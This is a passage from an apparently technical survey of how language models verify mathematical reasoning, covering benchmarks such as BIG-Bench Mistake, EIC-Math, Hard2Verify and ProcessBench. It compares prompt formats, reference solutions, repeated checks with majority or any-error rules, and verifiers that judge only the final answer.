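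The result applies to ordinary proofs when the solver turns the choice into a claim, such as "we may assume without loss of generality that x₀ is false". This claim is true exactly when ψ has a solution. A verifier that must decide whether the claim is true therefore has to decide whether ψ has a solution, but one that requires support for every claim can reject the step as a justification gap without doing so. Rejecting unsupported claims thus keeps checking fast, while accepting those that are true can make checking as hard as solving. The result also concerns the worst case, and most steps in most solutions are far from it.

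### Repairing an error after learning where it is

In 2023, GPT-4 achieved the best score for locating errors in BIG-Bench Mistake, 52.87%, when Tyen and colleagues asked it for a yes or no on each step in turn. The other four models scored between 14.78% and 48.33% with their best prompts.

The same team then tested repair by backtracking. PaLM 2 Unicorn, the Google model that wrote the chains, kept every step before the labelled error and rewrote the faulty step with more randomness, but with no hint about what was wrong. If the new step matched the old one, the model tried again, up to eight times. It then completed the chain. For comparison, the team repeated the procedure from a location picked at random. The table gives percentages of the chains that originally ended in a wrong or a right answer.

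| Task | Wrong answers put right, true location | Wrong answers put right, random location | Right answers spoiled, true location | Right answers spoiled, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.53 | 11.76 | 11.11 | 15.56 |
| Tracking objects | 43.92 | 20.39 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Logical deduction | 36.86 | 21.57 | 11.43 | 13.33 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.04 | 10.59 | 0 | 8.89 |
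| Dyck languages | 18.06 | 5.16 | 6.82 | 15.91 |

Across the five tasks, restarting from the true location of the error corrected about 403 of 1,524 wrong answers (26%), while restarting from a random location corrected about 190 (12%). Random locations sometimes work partly because restarting from any step before the error also rewrites the faulty step.

The paper's title claims that models "cannot find" errors but "can correct" them, which overstates how well they correct them. About three quarters of the wrong answers stayed wrong even when the model was given the error's location. The title also combines results from two models, since GPT-4 was the best at finding errors and PaLM 2 did the correcting. PaLM 2's best score for finding errors was 24.65%, and it corrected about a quarter of the wrong answers. These percentages measure different things, but they hardly suggest that PaLM 2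 is poor at finding errors and good at correcting them. The experiment does show that giving the location helps with correction.

Backtracking to a located error helps less when the solver is already good. Tyen and colleagues calculate that on tracking objects it would raise a starting accuracy of 50% to 68.6%, but lower one of 99% to 92.8%, because there would be more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. They also simulated locators of different quality and found that for most tasks the gains exceeded the losses once location accuracy reached about 60 to 70%, which GPT-4 did not reach overall. For each of the five tasks, they trained a much smaller model on the other four, and in four of the five cases it located errors better than PaLM 2 Unicorn. On Dyck languages, for example, it scored 33.57% against 10.98%. This suggests that a model can, to some extent, learn to locate errors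 separately from learning the task itself.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, compared how well models locate errors in solutions to word problems with how well they correct them. Their dataset, EIC-Math, has 1,800 flawed solutions. GPT-4 made each one by planting a single error in a correct solution, using nine error types such as a wrong calculation, a wrong unit or a missing step. Human evaluators checked 180 of the solutions and found that 92.5% met the specification.

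| Model | Named the faulty step, GSM8K | Reached the right answer, GSM8K | Named the faulty step, MathQA | Reached the right answer, MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.3 | 88.3–90.1 | 71.4 | 81.0–83.4 |
| GLM-4 | 64.0 | 80.4–85.3 | 55.1 | 57.4–69.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 14.7 | 16.9–29.6 | 17.3 | 14.1–27.4 |

The ranges cover two versions of the correction prompt, with and without worked examples. GPT-4 and GLM-4, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, corrected solutions more often than they located the errors. But Li and colleagues scored correction by the final answer, so a model could ignore the flawed solution, solve the problem from scratch and get full marks. Strong models probably do this on easy problems. Backtracking is a better test of repair because the model has to build on the solver's earlier steps.

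Planted errors may also differ from the errors that solvers make on their own. MR-GSM8K, a set from 2023, avoids this problem by using solutions that models wrote to GSM8K problems, with human labels on each step. However, Pandit and colleagues consider the set easy and the models that wrote its solutions weak, and they say the same of most tests before Hard2Verify.

Models have since become much better at both solving problems and checking solutions. GPT-5 locates about 63% of the first errors in Hard2Verify, a much harder test than sorting words. The improvement seems to have come largely with reasoning training. GPT-4.1, which did not have this training, located 12.03% of the same errors, while o4-mini, a small reasoning-trained model that OpenAI released in the same month of 2025, located 41.77%.

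### Solving the problem and missing the error

EIC-Math gives some indirect evidence that a model can miss an error in a solution to a problem it can solve. Li and colleagues cite another team's result that GPT-4 scored 97% on GSM8K. Given GSM8K solutions with planted errors, GPT-4 named the wrong step or none in 15.7% of cases. Even if those cases include all of the 3% of problems it could not solve, that leaves 12.7% in which it could have solved the problem but still missed the error. The true figure may be somewhat lower because some of the planted errors are faulty and the 97% comes from a different setup.

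The MetaMath models, a family of open models fine-tuned on mathematics, show the gap between solving and criticising more clearly. They scored well on GSM8K problems but had almost no ability to identify or correct errors. Li and colleagues suspect that they overfitted to the problems. Another possibility is that narrow training taught them to answer every prompt with a solution, even when the task was different. LLaMA-2-7B, by contrast, did better on the error tasks than on solving problems. But every chain in the main test contained an error, and LLaMA-2-7B called 91.4% of the GSM8K chains flawed while identifying the step with the error in only 18.4%, so it may simply have tended to call any chain flawed.

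Giving the verifier a correct solution is the most direct way to rule out a lack of solving ability as the reason it misses errors. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models given one still struggled to find the first error in a student's work. In one example, the student takes six steps and introduces an unknown x, while the reference solution takes three and never uses x. The two share no intermediate value until the student's fourth step. The verifier can tell from the reference solution that the student's answer is wrong, but not which of the six steps contains the first error.

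The models did much better when they instead received a corrected version of the student's own solution, especially the more capable models. The paper concludes from this that general problem-solving ability has little bearing on finding errors, which seems too strong. To write the corrected version, a model has to solve the problem by the student's route, which is a more demanding kind of problem solving, and find the error on the way. A verifier that has the corrected version can then compare the two solutions line by line and stop at the first difference.

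A verifier that doesn't solve the problem can't detect some errors. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), only 32.9% of the solver's failed solutions contain a false equation. In the rest, the two most common faults are a wrong plan carried out correctly and a misread question answered correctly. One solution multiplies 16 eggs by the 3 eaten at breakfast, which the problem doesn't call for, and makes no other mistake. The paper's detector, which relied on the structure of the solution and on trained classifiers, flagged 12% of the solutions with wrong plans and 18.3% of the correct solutions. A critic that reads the question and works out what to do with the eggs has information that this detector lacked, but it has to solve at least part of the problem to get it.

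The cleanest test would have one model solve problems and find the first error in given solutions to them, then compare its accuracy at finding errors on the problems it solved and the ones it failed. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) comes closest. It gives both tasks to tutoring systems built on GPT-4 and GPT-5, which must name the earliest error in a solution or answer −1 if there is none. Sometimes a tutor solves a problem but misses the earliest error in the given solution, and the reverse also happens.

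In other cases, a tutor fails to solve the problem but judges the solution correctly. The GPT-4 tutor got a problem about the sum of two cubes wrong, then accepted a sound solution and noted that it applied the identity properly. We would expect this if following a derivation is easier than finding it. However, the solutions in both examples the paper names are sound, so a lenient verifier that accepts nearly everything would also have judged them correctly. A tutor that could not solve a problem but identified the faulty step in a solution would be much stronger evidence.

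### Whether checking is easier than producing

Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each verify their own solutions to problems in Hard2Verify. For each solution, they compared the share of steps the model had got right as a solver with the share it labelled correctly as a verifier. The share labelled correctly was higher for all but a few problems, which the team took as a hopeful sign that verifiers may not need to be as capable as the solvers they check.

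The comparison sets a low bar. A verifier that calls every step correct is right about the correct steps and wrong about the others, so its verification rate equals the solve rate exactly. If *s* is the solve rate, and TPR and TNR are the acceptance and catch rates for steps, then

$$\text{verification rate} = s \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-s)\cdot\text{TNR},$$

and this exceeds *s* whenever (1 − *s*) · TNR is greater than *s* · (1 − TPR). In other words, the verifier only has to catch more incorrect steps than the number of correct steps it wrongly rejects. Across Hard2Verify, 58% of steps are correct, so a verifier that rejects 5% of the correct steps beats the line if it catches just 7% of the incorrect ones. The table shows what the published rates imply for all 1,860 steps, including those that the verifier did not write.

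| Verifier | Acceptance rate, steps | Catch rate, steps | Steps labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every step | 100 | 0 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.43 | 10.13 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.24 | 14.10 | 63.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.50 | 43.72 | 74.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.15 | 78.59 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5 | 94.35 | 78.72 | 87.8 |

Llama-3.3-70B scores above the 58.1% line even though it located almost no first errors. The solve rate is also an odd measure of solving, because a proof with nine correct steps out of ten is not a solution.

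Whole solutions give a fairer comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 4 fully correct solutions out of 72. If 42 of the 200 solutions are fully correct, as the published rates imply, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro together wrote the other 38, out of their 128 solutions (30%). As a verifier, GPT-5 correctly judged whether a solution was sound in about 184 of the 200 cases (92%). Rejecting every solution would have scored 79%. GPT-5 also gave the right location for the error, or correctly found none, in about 132 cases (66%). Accepting every solution would have scored 21% on this measure.

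These figures suggest that checking solutions was easier than writing them for the strongest models of 2025, at least on olympiad problems. The evidence is not conclusive, because GPT-5 wrote more sound solutions than Gemini, so its own solve rate was above 30%, and more than a third of the solutions it judged came from Claude, whose errors were the easiest to catch.

Weaker models accept almost everything, so it is unclear whether they can check reasoning at all. When Pandit and colleagues ranked the critics by score, the order roughly matched their ability to solve very hard problems. They suggest that a model may need some baseline ability to solve problems before it can verify solutions. That is plausible, but the ranking is weak evidence for it. Larger models with more reasoning training tend to be better at both tasks, so the two abilities would rise together even if neither depended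 on the other.

The answer also depends on the task. Lu and colleagues averaged results over many models and found that verifiers tended to be more accurate on tasks where solvers were more accurate. Some tasks were easier to verify than this trend predicted. A sudoku or satisfiability puzzle can take a long search to solve but a few seconds to check. A matrix product can also be checked quickly, by multiplying both sides by a random vector and comparing the results, although Lu and colleagues cite matrix multiplication as a task with no such shortcut. A model that doesn't use this method has to redo the whole product.

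For factual questions, the evidence is more mixed. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites earlier work that found no advantage for verification over generation when the open model Qwen-2 was tested on Natural Questions, a factual question set. In the paper's own experiments with invented facts, verification outperformed generation only within a particular range of exposure to the facts in training. This may be because a verifier can follow the reasons in a proof but can only compare a bare date or name with what it already knows.

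Sunkaraneni and colleagues had a model attempt each problem several times, then used a model to choose one attempt without seeing the correct answer. On the two hardest levels of MATH, a single attempt was right 48.8% of the time, at least one attempt was right 75.0% of the time, and the selector reached 71.2%, which is 85% of the gain that perfect selection would give. On a hard set of formal proofs, the corresponding figures were 19.5%, 32.3% and 25.0%, or 43% of the possible gain, and the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.064). Selecting is easier than verifying, because a selector only has to prefer a good attempt to a bad one, not judge whether any attempt is sound.

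Criticising a solution also involves both producing and checking, because a critic has to search the whole solution for an error and someone then has to decide whether the objection holds. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* gives these jobs to separate components, an error proposer and an error validator, and measures them with AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen good item above a randomly chosen bad one (0.5 is chance). The open model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged one stated objection at a time. The two scores are for different sets of items, so the difference between them doesn't mean that splitting the work makes the final verdict more accurate by the same amount. The 0.90 also doesn't account for errors that the proposer failed to raise.

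## How to ask a model to find the error

The wording of a request can matter as much as the choice of model. On Hard2Verify, gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, scores 45.3 balanced F1 for error location when the prompt asks for the number of the first bad step. It scores 57.8 when the prompt asks for a label on every step and a program picks out the first "no". That is about the same as the score of o3, a flagship OpenAI model of the same year, with the first prompt. Anyone setting up a verifier also has to decide whether to supply a reference solution and how to use any extra computing time.

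### One number, a label for every step, or one call per step

For BIG-Bench Mistake, Tyen and colleagues gave each model three worked examples and compared three prompts. With the whole-chain prompt, the model reads the full chain and replies with the number of the wrong step, or "No" if it finds no error. With the step-by-step prompt, the model judges each step in a separate call, seeing the chain only up to that step and none of its earlier verdicts. The first step it marks "No" is taken as the location of the error. The third prompt is the same as the second, except that the model writes out its reasoning before each verdict.

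The table shows GPT-4's scores. "Overall" is plain accuracy over all five tasks, and the other columns give separate scores for sound and flawed chains on two of the tasks.

| Prompt | Overall | Word sorting, sound | Word sorting, flawed | Dyck, sound | Dyck, flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chain | 39.8 | 88.2 | 28.2 | 98.4 | 7.4 |
| Step by step | 52.9 | 82.4 | 39.5 | 78.6 | 40.8 |
| Step by step, reasoned | 43.4 | 58.8 | 30.8 | 13.8 | 43.9 |

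Going step by step raised the overall score by 13 points, but GPT-4 also began to reject more sound chains. Tyen and colleagues suggest a simple reason. If every call has some chance of reporting a mistake, more calls mean a greater chance that at least one of them does. For a false-alarm rate *f* per call and a sound chain of *n* steps, the acceptance rate is

$$\text{TPR} = (1-f)^n .$$

Dyck chains average 24.5 steps. At that length, an acceptance rate of 78.6% implies a false-alarm rate of about 1% per call, which would look excellent in a test of single steps. The reasoned prompt's acceptance rate of 13.8% implies about 8% per call. Early false alarms also lead to wrong answers on flawed chains. If the real error is at step 13, a verifier with an 8% false-alarm rate will object to at least one of the twelve sound steps before it more than 60% of the time.

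Much of this doesn't show in the overall column because most chains in the set are flawed, so a prompt that makes the model stricter gains more on flawed chains than it loses on correct ones. On a balanced set, the step-by-step prompt would have a smaller lead, or none on some tasks. The effects of asking for reasons before each verdict also varied widely by task. On tracking objects, it raised GPT-4's catch rate from 62.7% to 92.3% and barely changed the acceptance rate. On logical deduction, it lowered the catch rate from 67.0% to 10.5%.

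Pandit and colleagues compared the one-number and step-label prompts on Hard2Verify, with one call per chain for each prompt. Their published scores are precise enough that a reader who knows the split of 42 sound and 158 flawed chains can work out how many chains each score represents.

| Verifier | Balanced F1, one number | Balanced F1, step labels | Sound chains accepted (of 42) | First errors located (of 158) |
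|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 75.7 | 33 → 36 | 99 → 107 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 62.8 | 22 → 34 | 83 → 81 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 45.3 | 57.8 | 22 → 38 | 63 → 67 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 45.2 | 33.6 | 37 → 41 | 48 → 32 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.3 | 11.9 | 39 → 41 | 19 → 10 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 16.4 | 10.7 | 18 → 38 | 16 → 9 |

Of the 23 models compared, twelve had a higher balanced F1 when asked to label every step, and eleven had a lower one. Pandit and colleagues hypothesize that labelling every step makes a model look more closely at each, which helps a model that can judge single steps well and can hurt one that can't. They advise testing both prompts on each verifier.

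Step labels made 19 of the 23 models, including weak ones such as Qwen2.5-72B, accept more sound chains, but 13 of the 23 located fewer errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten points entirely by rejecting fewer sound chains, since it located two fewer errors. So labelling every step in one reply seems mostly to make a verifier more lenient. That helps a model that was rejecting too many sound chains and hurts one that was already missing most errors, like Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance.

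The number of sound chains is also small. GPT-5 accepted three more sound chains and located eight more errors, and this improvement could easily be smaller or larger on another 200 solutions.

Judging each step made GPT-4 stricter but most of the Hard2Verify models more lenient. A possible explanation is that GPT-4 made a fresh judgment on every call, while the Hard2Verify models wrote all their labels in one reply and could fall into repeating "yes". Nobody has tested this directly, and the models and problems also differ. The two one-call prompts may also differ less than they appear to, because Zhou and colleagues observed that verifiers usually work through a chain step by step even when they only have to report one number.

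### Supplying a reference solution

A user who has a correct solution can show it to the verifier. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* tested this with 1,002 wrong student attempts at grade-school problems, a set called VtG, and 2,077 flawed solutions to harder problems from PRM800K, a set of step-labelled solutions that OpenAI released in 2023. Each model tried to locate the first error under three conditions: with no reference, with the dataset's reference solution, and with a corrected version of the student's solution. Each model wrote its own corrected version from the reference and the student's work, and had to make as few edits as possible while keeping the student's method.

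| Model | VtG: none | VtG: reference | VtG: corrected | PRM800K: none | PRM800K: reference | PRM800K: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 42.5 | 49.5 | 61.3 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 33.0 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 49.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 54.9 | 64.1 | 63.7 | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |
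| Random step | 18.3 | | | 9.5 | | |

A reference solution helped nearly every model, by 4 to 15 points, but the best model still missed more than a third of the errors on grade-school problems. A corrected version of the solution added 12 points on VtG for Llama-3-70B but only 1 for GPT-4o and nothing for LearnLM-1.5-Pro, a Google model tuned for tutoring. The paper's introduction says the more capable models gained the most, while its conclusion says the smaller ones did. The VtG results support the conclusion. Most models gained on the longer PRM800K solutions, so the corrected version seems worth the extra model call when solutions are long or the model is less capable.

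The method can fail, as it did with Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model Alibaba tuned to solve math problems. The model often left the student's error in place and then made false deductions in later steps to reach the reference answer anyway. In the paper's example, it gives several contradictory values of *x*, though it gets the same step right when it solves the problem on its own. Human readers judged only 69.6% of its corrections accurate, against more than 93% for most of the other models. A wrong correction is worse than none, because the verifier then compares the student's work with a solution that contains the same mistake.

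The type of error also affects where models place it. Misreadings of the question make up 28.6% of the errors in VtG, more than any other type. Models tended to place them later than they occurred, probably because a misread question often leads to several lines of correct arithmetic before anything looks wrong.

Both datasets contain only flawed solutions, so the experiment can't show whether a reference leads a verifier to reject correct solutions that take a different route. This seems quite likely for a model that compares texts instead of checking steps. A user can test for this by giving the verifier correct solutions that use unusual methods.

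Without a reference solution, a user can ask the verifier to solve the problem first, though it may then judge the chain by its answer. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) warns that ProcessBench problems have been public for years, so a verifier may remember the standard solution from training and already have a reference. It would then do worse on a new problem than its ProcessBench score suggests.

### Longer thinking and repeated checks

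Pandit and colleagues tried two ways of using more computation to check the same chain. One was to let the verifier reason for longer. The gpt-oss models and GPT-5 have low, medium and high settings for this. Moving from low to high raised balanced F1 on step labels from 59.7 to 70.9 for gpt-oss-20B and from 61.5 to 74.6 for gpt-oss-120B. GPT-5 improved by 12.3% in relative terms to reach 85.8, which implies a score of about 76 at the low setting.

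The other way was to combine many short checks by voting. The team drew 32 judgments per chain from gpt-oss-20B at its low setting, resampled groups of 4 to 16, and took the majority label for each step. The score hardly changed, and even 16 short checks scored well below one long check. Pandit and colleagues think this is because checking is sequential, so more time on each step works better than several "rushed" judgments.

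That can't be the whole explanation, because short checks do better under a different rule for combining them. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (2026, first appeared November 2025), Huang, Tang and colleagues reject a proof if any one of several checks reports an error. They compared this rule with majority voting on 300 graded proofs of olympiad problems. As the number of checks grew, majority voting stayed flat while the any-error rule kept improving.

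The difference arises because a single check rarely spots a subtle error. If a verifier notices a particular gap in 30% of its runs, a majority of five independent runs will report it only 16% of the time, so voting makes the verifier worse at catching it. Under the any-error rule, at least one of the five runs reports the gap 83% of the time. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper, states that majority voting improves on a single vote only if that vote is right more than half the time.

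The price of the any-error rule is false alarms. Take a check that catches 60% of flawed chains and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones, and run it three times. If the runs are independent, then

$$\text{TNR}_3 = 1 - 0.4^3 = 0.936, \qquad \text{false alarms}_3 = 1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271 .$$

Going from one check to three raises the catch rate from 60% to 94% and the false alarm rate from 10% to 27%. Balanced F1 rises from 72 to 82, but whether the trade is good depends on the share of chains that are sound. In a batch of 1,000 chains of which 100 are sound, one check accepts 90 sound and 360 flawed chains, so 20% of the accepted chains are sound. Three checks accept 73 sound and 58 flawed chains, so 56% are sound. Someone screening attempts at a hard problem would willingly lose 17 sound chains for that improvement. But a teacher who used three checks to mark a class in which most answers are right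 would reject about a quarter of the correct work.

### Why repeated checks are not independent

The 94% and 27% are too high for real verifiers because runs of one model on one chain share the same weights, prompt and input. Suppose half the errors are easy, with a 90% chance of detection per run, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. The average is still 60% per run, but three runs together catch 83% of the errors instead of 94%. More runs would not find the hard errors if the model had no chance of detecting them.

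False alarms also cluster, so extra passes wrongly reject fewer sound proofs than they would if the passes were independent. Huang and colleagues' figures give a rough measure of the effect. A single pass by GPT-5-mini accepted 92.3% of the sound proofs. If twelve passes were independent, all twelve would accept a sound proof only 38% of the time, and balanced F1 could not exceed 55 even if the passes caught every flawed proof. The reported score for twelve passes is 87, which requires an acceptance rate of at least 77%, so the passes must have repeatedly rejected the same minority of sound proofs.

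Some of those proofs probably did contain errors. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 of GPT-5-mini's false alarms on olympiad proofs by hand and concluded that 10 identified a critical error the graders had missed, 6 concerned minor faults, and 4 were nonsense. For the small open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 false alarms were nonsense. The reviewers were judging their own method, so outside reviewers might accept fewer of the objections, but the difference between the two models is large. A strict rule is much safer with a verifier whose objections are usually real.

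Using a different model for some of the checks reduces the overlap. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a system that searches for proofs and has verifiers built on different companies' models review each attempt. In three of twelve cases, the Gemini verifier approved an attempt at an open problem and the GPT verifier rejected it. In one of the three, the Gemini verifier called the proof "mathematically rigorous, complete". With Gemini alone, the system would have announced a solution three times. Further runs of the same Gemini model might well have repeated the wrong approvals. Twelve cases from one project are too few to say how often this happens, but they show how confident a wrong approval can sound.

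Checks can also differ in which part of the proof they judge. Huang and colleagues tested a "progressive" scheme that checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops once any check reports an error. In every check, the model sees the full proof but judges only the assigned part. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) goes further by having a model rewrite the proof as separate modules, which a verifier checks in turn. The table compares Huang and colleagues' schemes by balanced F1 and by cost in output tokens (the units of text a model writes), with input tokens converted at their lower price.

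| Verifier | Scheme | Balanced F1 | Tokens per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | One pass | 78 | 2,976 |
| GPT-5-mini | Twelve whole-proof passes | 87 | 35,676 |
| GPT-5-mini | Progressive, up to seven checks | 85 | 7,147 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | One pass | 52 | 3,089 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Twelve whole-proof passes | 77 | 40,667 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Progressive, up to seven checks | 79 | 11,680 |

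The progressive scheme gets most of the benefit with between a fifth and a third of the tokens, partly because it stops early on obviously bad proofs. With GPT-5-mini, Huang and colleagues also found it more efficient than raising the reasoning setting. So longer thinking, which Pandit and colleagues prefer, is better than majority voting but perhaps not than every way of using parallel checks.

All of these results concern whether the whole proof is sound. Huang and colleagues didn't score error location, and the any-error rule is harder to apply to it. If one check objects to step 3 and another to step 7, choosing the earlier step lets a false alarm at step 3 hide a correct report at step 7. Huang and colleagues' prompt also asks for the "most harmful error" instead of the first, and tells the model to accept a proof whose faults are minor and easily fixed. Anyone who wants the first error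 has to change the prompt, and should probably use a second call to re-check each reported error before choosing the earliest. In *AndroidFlux* (2026), which locates first errors in logs of AI agents operating phones, a similar re-check raised precision from 87.2% to 90.8% and left recall almost unchanged.

### More checks or more solutions

When the user controls the solver as well, extra computation could go into new solutions instead. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared two ways of using the same budget. Under self-consistency, the model writes many solutions and the most common final answer wins. Under verification, it writes fewer solutions, checks each one several times, and returns the one with the highest average verdict. If a check costs λ times as much as a solution, then S solutions with V checks each cost

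$$C = S(1 + \lambda V).$$

With λ = 2, eight solutions with four checks each cost as much as 72 unchecked solutions.

With small compute budgets, self-consistency, which takes a vote among solutions, did better than verifying them. On MATH, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B needed eight times the computation to match self-consistency by verifying, and 128 times to beat its best score by 3.8%. The reasoning-trained QwQ-32B needed four times the computation on the AIME 2025 competition and gained 2.5% at sixteen times. Verifying helped more on hard problems. On AIME 2024, it nearly doubled the small Llama model's score, using 256 times the computation. A good verifier can pick out a correct answer that only one solution in fifty reaches, which a vote would miss. Fine-tuning a model to check solutions also cut the computation it needed, to as little as a sixteenth.

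Singhi and colleagues found that once the budget C is large enough for checking, the best number of solutions grows as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution grows as C^0.39. With ten times the budget, it is best to generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and run about 2.5 times as many checks on each.

This comparison relies on matching final answers, so it doesn't work for proofs. It is also of little use to someone who has a single solution by another author and wants to know where it goes wrong. But the averaging is still useful, because a chain that 6 of 16 checks reject is more doubtful than one that only 1 rejects, though a majority vote accepts both and the any-error rule rejects both. A user who keeps the count can choose the cut-off afterwards, using chains with known labels.

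### A checklist and the symptoms of failure

1. Collect chains with known labels, both sound and flawed, that resemble the ones to be checked. With 50 sound chains, an acceptance rate of 80% has a standard error of nearly 6 points, so small differences between prompts mean little.
2. State the labelling rule in the prompt, including how to treat justification gaps, corrected mistakes and small slips.
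3. Try the one-number prompt and the step-label prompt on the same chains, and record the acceptance rate and catch rate separately.
4. Use the highest reasoning setting that the budget allows before adding repeated checks.
5. If the verifier still misses errors, add checks that cover different parts of the chain or use a different model, and keep the number of rejections.
6. Re-check each reported error before naming the first one.

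| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier accepts nearly every chain, including badly flawed ones | A weak model, a low reasoning setting, or majority voting | The one-number prompt, longer thinking or the any-error rule; failing these, a stronger model |
| It rejects long sound chains much more often than short ones | A small false-alarm rate repeated over many calls | Larger parts per call, or all the labels in one reply |
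| It rejects flawed chains but often names too early a step | False alarms on the steps before the error | A second call that re-checks the reported step |
| It often names too late a step | A misread question followed by correct working | An instruction to compare the opening steps with the question |
| Most of its objections concern typos or obvious claims | No rule in the prompt for minor faults | An explicit rule, with two or three examples |
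| It flags the point where a solution departs from the reference | A reference that takes another route | A corrected version of the solver's own work |
| The corrected version contradicts itself but ends on the right answer | A model forcing the reference answer | Another model to write the correction |
| Repeated checks all approve a chain with a known error | A blind spot that the runs share | A check by a different model |

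## Verifiers that judge the answer and not the steps

A verifier can judge a chain of reasoning without checking any of its steps. It works out the answer itself, or recalls it from training, and compares it with the chain's final answer. If the two match, it accepts the steps, and if they differ, it looks for a step to mark as wrong. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists a form of this habit, "fallacy oversight", among judges' biases. In the paper's example, one response concludes that 3.8 is greater than 3.11 because 3.8 has fewer digits, and another because 0.8 is greater than 0.11. Both conclusions are right, so a judge that looks only at conclusions can't tell the responses apart.

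In the pencil problem, a verifier using this shortcut computes 92 euros and can immediately reject an answer of 112. But it cannot tell from the mismatch whether the solver miscounted the pencils, mispriced the pens or added wrongly. It would also accept a chain that wrongly counts 30 pencils but reaches 92 through a second error. Comparing answers therefore detects wrong answers, but it gives little help in locating the first error and misses any error that leaves the answer unchanged.

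### Solving and matching

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had fourteen open models and GPT-4o judge one another's solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logic. They counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right. When they read the verifiers' explanations, they found that the verifiers tended to solve the problems themselves and compare their solutions with the ones they were judging.

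In one case, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. Bob's bag holds six balls when he draws, two of them the same colour, so the answer is 2/6 = 1/3, which the solver got right. GPT-4o, as the verifier, accepted the steps that lead to 1/3, including the count of six outcomes with two favourable, but then gave the probability as 1/5 and rejected the solution.

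To see how common this was, the team sampled 5,000 correct solutions at each of four difficulty levels and had GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's explanations for the ones it had wrongly rejected. On hard problems, 39.1% of those explanations contained a mistake GPT-4o made in its own attempt to solve the problem. The count includes partial and implicit solutions, so it doesn't measure answer matching alone, but it shows that many false rejections come from the verifier's own mathematical mistakes rather than from anything it found in the chain.

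A little algebra shows what pure answer matching would do. Suppose the verifier solves the problem with probability *p*, regardless of whether the solver did, and that when both are wrong they give the same wrong answer with probability *c*. Then

$$\text{TPR} = p, \qquad \text{TNR} = 1 - (1-p)\,c,$$

where both rates refer to right and wrong answers, not to sound and flawed steps. If the answer can be any number, *c* is usually small, and even a weak verifier catches most wrong answers, though it also rejects many right ones. On a yes-or-no question, *c* is 1 and both rates equal *p*. With three options and a verifier that always picks a wrong one, the acceptance rate is 0 and the catch rate about 50%, for a balanced accuracy of 25%. Zhou and colleagues explain in this way why their verifiers did worse than chance on the hardest logic questions.

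Real verifiers do not follow the formula closely. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Pure matching would produce the second figure only if the two Qwen models repeatedly made the same mistakes, which may be part of the explanation. But the team also found that stronger solvers contradict themselves less and make fewer arithmetic slips, so their wrong solutions read well, and the verifier probably accepted many of them for that reason.

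Matching final answers fails on proofs, because every finished attempt ends with the statement to be proved and a verifier that compares endings accepts them all. Knowing that the theorem is true may even make the verifier less accurate, since it can supply a missing premise from its own knowledge and credit the solver with it. Questions that ask whether something is possible have nearly the same weakness, because a guess is often right. *Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures* (2025) reports 21 right answers with wrong solutions, 5% of all attempts, some of them on questions of this kind. Mixtral 8x7B, the weakest model, got four right answers out of 50 but no correct solutions.

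### How often right answers hide wrong steps

Zheng and colleagues found that among ProcessBench chains that reach the right final answer, the share with an error rises steeply as the problems get harder. The last two columns of the table, calculated from their counts, show how a verifier would score if it always knew the right answer but never read the steps.

| Part of ProcessBench | Right-answer chains | Of these, flawed | Catch rate of a perfect answer matcher (detection) | Its balanced F1 (detection) |
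|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 (3.5%) | 96.6 | 98.3 |
| MATH | 500 | 94 (18.8%) | 84.2 | 91.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 (32.2%) | 75.6 | 86.1 |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 (51.8%) | 65.9 | 79.4 |

On grade-school problems, a test of error detection can hardly distinguish a verifier that judges only the answer from one that reads the steps. Even on Omni-MATH, the answer-only verifier would get a respectable detection score, although more than half of the solutions it accepted would contain an error in their steps. Its score for locating the first error would be close to zero, which is another good reason to test for location.

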